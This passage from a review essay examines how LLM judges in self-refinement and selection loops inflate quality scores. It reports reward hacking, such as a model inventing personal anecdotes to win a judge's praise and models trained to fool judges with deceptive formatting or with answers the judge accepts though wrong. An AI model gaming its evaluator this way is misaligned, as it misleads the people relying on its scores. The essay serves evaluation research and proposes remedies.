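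A second opinion removes this inflation only if the second judge makes different errors. Suppose its errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6 with those of the first. It will then give the winner an average of 4.0 + 0.6 × 0.51, or about 4.3, and so confirm three fifths of an improvement that does not exist. The effect grows with the number of drafts:

| Drafts | Winner's score from the judge that chose it | Score from the second judge | True quality |
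|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 4.17 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 4.31 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 4.53 | 4.0 |

Drafts usually do differ in quality, and when they do, part of the gain is real. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing the best of four raises the score by 0.73 points and the quality by 0.36. The more alike the drafts are in quality, the smaller the real share of the gain. Similar drafts are also difficult for LLM judges to compare. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that judges such as ChatGPT agreed poorly with people when all the summaries being compared were of high quality. Newer judges may do better, but newer generators also produce drafts that are harder to tell apart.

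Selecting the drafts with the lowest scores and reporting how much they improved also inflates the measured gain. Some of these drafts scored low only because the judge happened to underrate them, and almost any rewording would raise their scores. The largest gains that Nguyen and colleagues report for LLM-ReSum, up to 39 percent in coverage and 50 percent in clarity, come from groups selected this way.

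### Revising to please a judge

Selection can only return a draft that the generator would have written anyway. Revision is less restricted because the judge's comments shape the new text. That text may exploit whatever the judge wrongly rewards, which researchers call reward hacking.

The problem is older than review loops. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a summarizer to score well with a model trained to judge summary quality. The paper includes samples from a version they optimized too heavily for those scores. Its summaries of online posts were long, poor and full of oddities, although they still gave the rough gist.

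Wahi describes a recent case in which only the instructions changed. A production system identified defects and explained its findings, and a judge checked whether the explanations matched the expected reasoning. An automatic search for better instructions found a version that used wording the judge was more likely to accept. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

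Tests of the judge can also give inflated results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that after engineers adjusted a judge's instructions on a subset of 15 code directories, its verdicts matched human labels 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9 percent with the same instructions. Designers who report a judge's agreement with people should therefore measure it on examples they did not use to write the judge's instructions.

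Wahi notes that when a pipeline uses a flawed judge, real quality can rise along with the judge's score, rise and then fall, or fall from the start, depending on where the judge's errors lie. Only an experiment can show which of these happens when a model revises its work to satisfy its own review.

### Essays that scored higher and higher

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment of this kind, although it used essays, not summaries. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people wrote for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and wrote feedback. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. The loop ran for five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles.

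The researchers hired 23 human graders with humanities backgrounds and gave them the same scoring guide. Three graders scored each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions. Another copy of the model, which the researchers call the offline judge, scored each version in isolation. It saw none of the conversation and did not influence the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the revised essays much higher than the graders did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human ratings levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few revisions.

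The offline judge used the same model and scoring guide as the judge that took part in the revisions, but its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore can't have come simply from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays or preferring its own writing style. Something about taking part in the revisions seems to have raised the scores.

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When author and judge both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and when both saw three, the divergence was larger. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the difference between judge and human scores was not statistically significant. With only 23 essays in each setting, that result doesn't rule out inflation. But the amount of text alone can't explain the pattern, because the mismatched pairs saw more rounds in total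 than the pair that saw one each.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the scoring guide in the same ways because they are the same model, and that sharing a conversation makes this worse. But the offline judge should have misread the guide too, so shared misreading doesn't fully explain the results. The judge in the loop may instead have given credit because it could see the author following its advice. This explanation is also incomplete, because the judge could see earlier rounds in the mismatched settings too.

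Some of the conversations printed in the paper suggest how scores can rise without the text improving. In one, GPT-4's feedback as judge twice included a request for personal anecdotes in an essay about happiness. GPT-4 as author then made up two stories that were not in the original essay, one about a hard semester at college and, a round later, one about a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. After the first story was added, the score for depth rose from 7 to 9, and the judge's feedback included praise for the anecdote for making the essay more personal. In a summary, a request to explain the fall in bus passengers could produce "because of higher fares" in the same way, although a reviewer with the minutes might notice.

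The scores were noisy. In one conversation with GPT-3.5, the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7.

Inflation was weaker with GPT-4. The scores it gave were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Both models are now old. The experiment shows that a self-checking loop can inflate scores, but it always used the same model for both roles, so it didn't test whether using a different model as judge would reduce the inflation.

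No one seems to have repeated the experiment on summaries with current models and human graders in every round. The closest evidence on summaries is *SummIt*, in which revision barely raised people's ratings and even lowered the FactCC score when the model had a list of extracted facts.

### Judges without a reference answer

Newer evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can measure real quality exactly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that see a question and a proposed answer but not the correct answer. A small open model, Qwen3 4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and was then trained to produce more of the kind it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 93.8 percent of its answers, up from 71.6 percent, while the share that was correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

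Zhou's headline figure is a 74-point gap between acceptance and accuracy, but 51 of those points existed before training, so the inflation was about 23 points. The judge's scores did not inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, so the cause was rewarding the judge's approval, not the training method.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem. This leaves a lot of room for inflation, since:

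acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

Measured accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a generator that is right 95 percent of the time can be overrated by at most 5 points. When the models could reason before answering, their accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap shrank to 9 to 13 points. For summaries, the limit depends on what is scored. If 98 percent of sentences are faithful, sentence-level faithfulness can be overrated by at most 2 points, but the faithfulness of whole summaries, or their coverage, could be overrated by much more.

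Zhou then gave the wrong answers to other judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge in the loop | 65% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

The outside judges were also fooled, though less than the judge in the loop, much like the second judge with correlated errors in the example of the four drafts. The rate rose by 26 points for the judge in the loop, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Using a different model as the judge in the loop did not prevent the problem either. When Qwen was trained against Llama's verdicts, a gap of about 40 points remained between acceptance and accuracy.

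The result also varied by chance. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma as both generator and judge, and the scores became inflated in three of the runs.

Choosing among drafts inflated measured quality even without any training. Another small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the model's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. When it chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

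There is some evidence that strong judges resist this kind of exploitation. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but they mostly failed to fool GPT-4o. Zhou's judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Qwen3 4B had accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, even when instructed to recompute the solution and reject the answer if in doubt. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent, although the proposed answer was visible throughout. The judge had been able to solve the problems, but the proposed answer had biased its verdicts.

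Requiring a judge to commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. In the programming test, this requirement made a judge with 8 billion parameters more reliable, and its overestimate for the best of 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Unlike a mathematics problem, a summary has no single correct answer that a program can compare with the judge's. If a reviewer first wrote its own summary of the council meeting, it might include the library vote and skip the bus figures, and neither difference would be a fault in the draft. Zhou leaves such open-ended texts to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a set of criteria instead.

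To check the facts in a summary, a designer could have one agent turn each claim into a question that leaves out the crucial detail, such as "On what date will the library close?" A reviewer that has the minutes but has not seen the draft would answer "14 April", and comparing this with the draft's "24 April" would reveal the error. The reviewer must also be allowed to answer that the minutes don't contain the information. The question "Why did passenger numbers fall?" implies that the council heard a reason, so a model that tends to supply causes might answer "higher fares", repeating the draft's error.

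To catch omissions, the reviewer could first list the decisions and figures that a good summary needs and only then read the draft, so that the draft can't influence the list. However, Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes worked in this order and still missed most omissions.

The benefit for summaries would probably be smaller than in Zhou's main experiment, because in most summarization pipelines the generator and reviewer are equally capable and read the same document. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, while the generator, which had to answer without reasoning, got only about 20 percent right.

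Zhou's theory also shows what could go wrong. If the judge forms its answer independently of the proposed one, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the questions the generator got wrong

In a self-check, those questions are about the passages that the model misread while drafting, so its accuracy on them may be far below its usual level. If it misreads the date in the minutes as 24 April again, the two answers will match and the wrong date will look confirmed.

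### Which published gains could be inflated

People preferred LLM-ReSum's revised summaries in blind comparisons, which is the best evidence that self-checking does more than inflate scores. Some of the improvement must have been real, especially in coverage.

These preferences don't show how much of the score gain was real, because they record only which version was better, not by how much. The support is also weaker for accuracy than for coverage. The students could call two versions equal, and the published percentages don't separate ties from cases where the first draft was better. A loop can therefore improve its summaries and still inflate their scores, and LLM-ReSum may well do both.

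LLM judges also tend to agree with people when no pipeline is optimizing for the judges' approval. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models scored one another's summaries and human-written ones. The human summaries won 70 to 95 percent of comparisons against each model. The judges' scores supported the human graders' conclusion that the models wrote polished but less informative summaries. Differences that large are easier to detect than those between two revisions of one draft, but the result is consistent with how Pan and colleagues' offline judge behaved.

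For the other pipelines, the risk of inflated scores depends on how closely the final grader was tied to the review process. SummQ's reviewers did not have access to the human-written summaries used to compute its main scores, so the generators could not have learned from the reviewers' comments how to tailor their output to that measure. People also preferred SummQ's output.

The risk of inflated scores is higher for LiRA, because the model that wrote the reviews also graded their citations. If it misread an abstract while writing, it could misread it again while grading. MAMM-Refine used two graders from outside its refinement loop, but one of them, GPT-4, comes from the same company as a model in the loop, and no person checked the gains.

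After *SummIt*, the Expert-Editor framework gives the clearest warning of possible inflation. Its comparing agent always kept the version it considered better, so faithfulness should not have fallen if its choices had all been right. But faithfulness fell in two of six tests according to FactCC, which played no part in the choices. No human evaluation checked whether the agent or FactCC was right.
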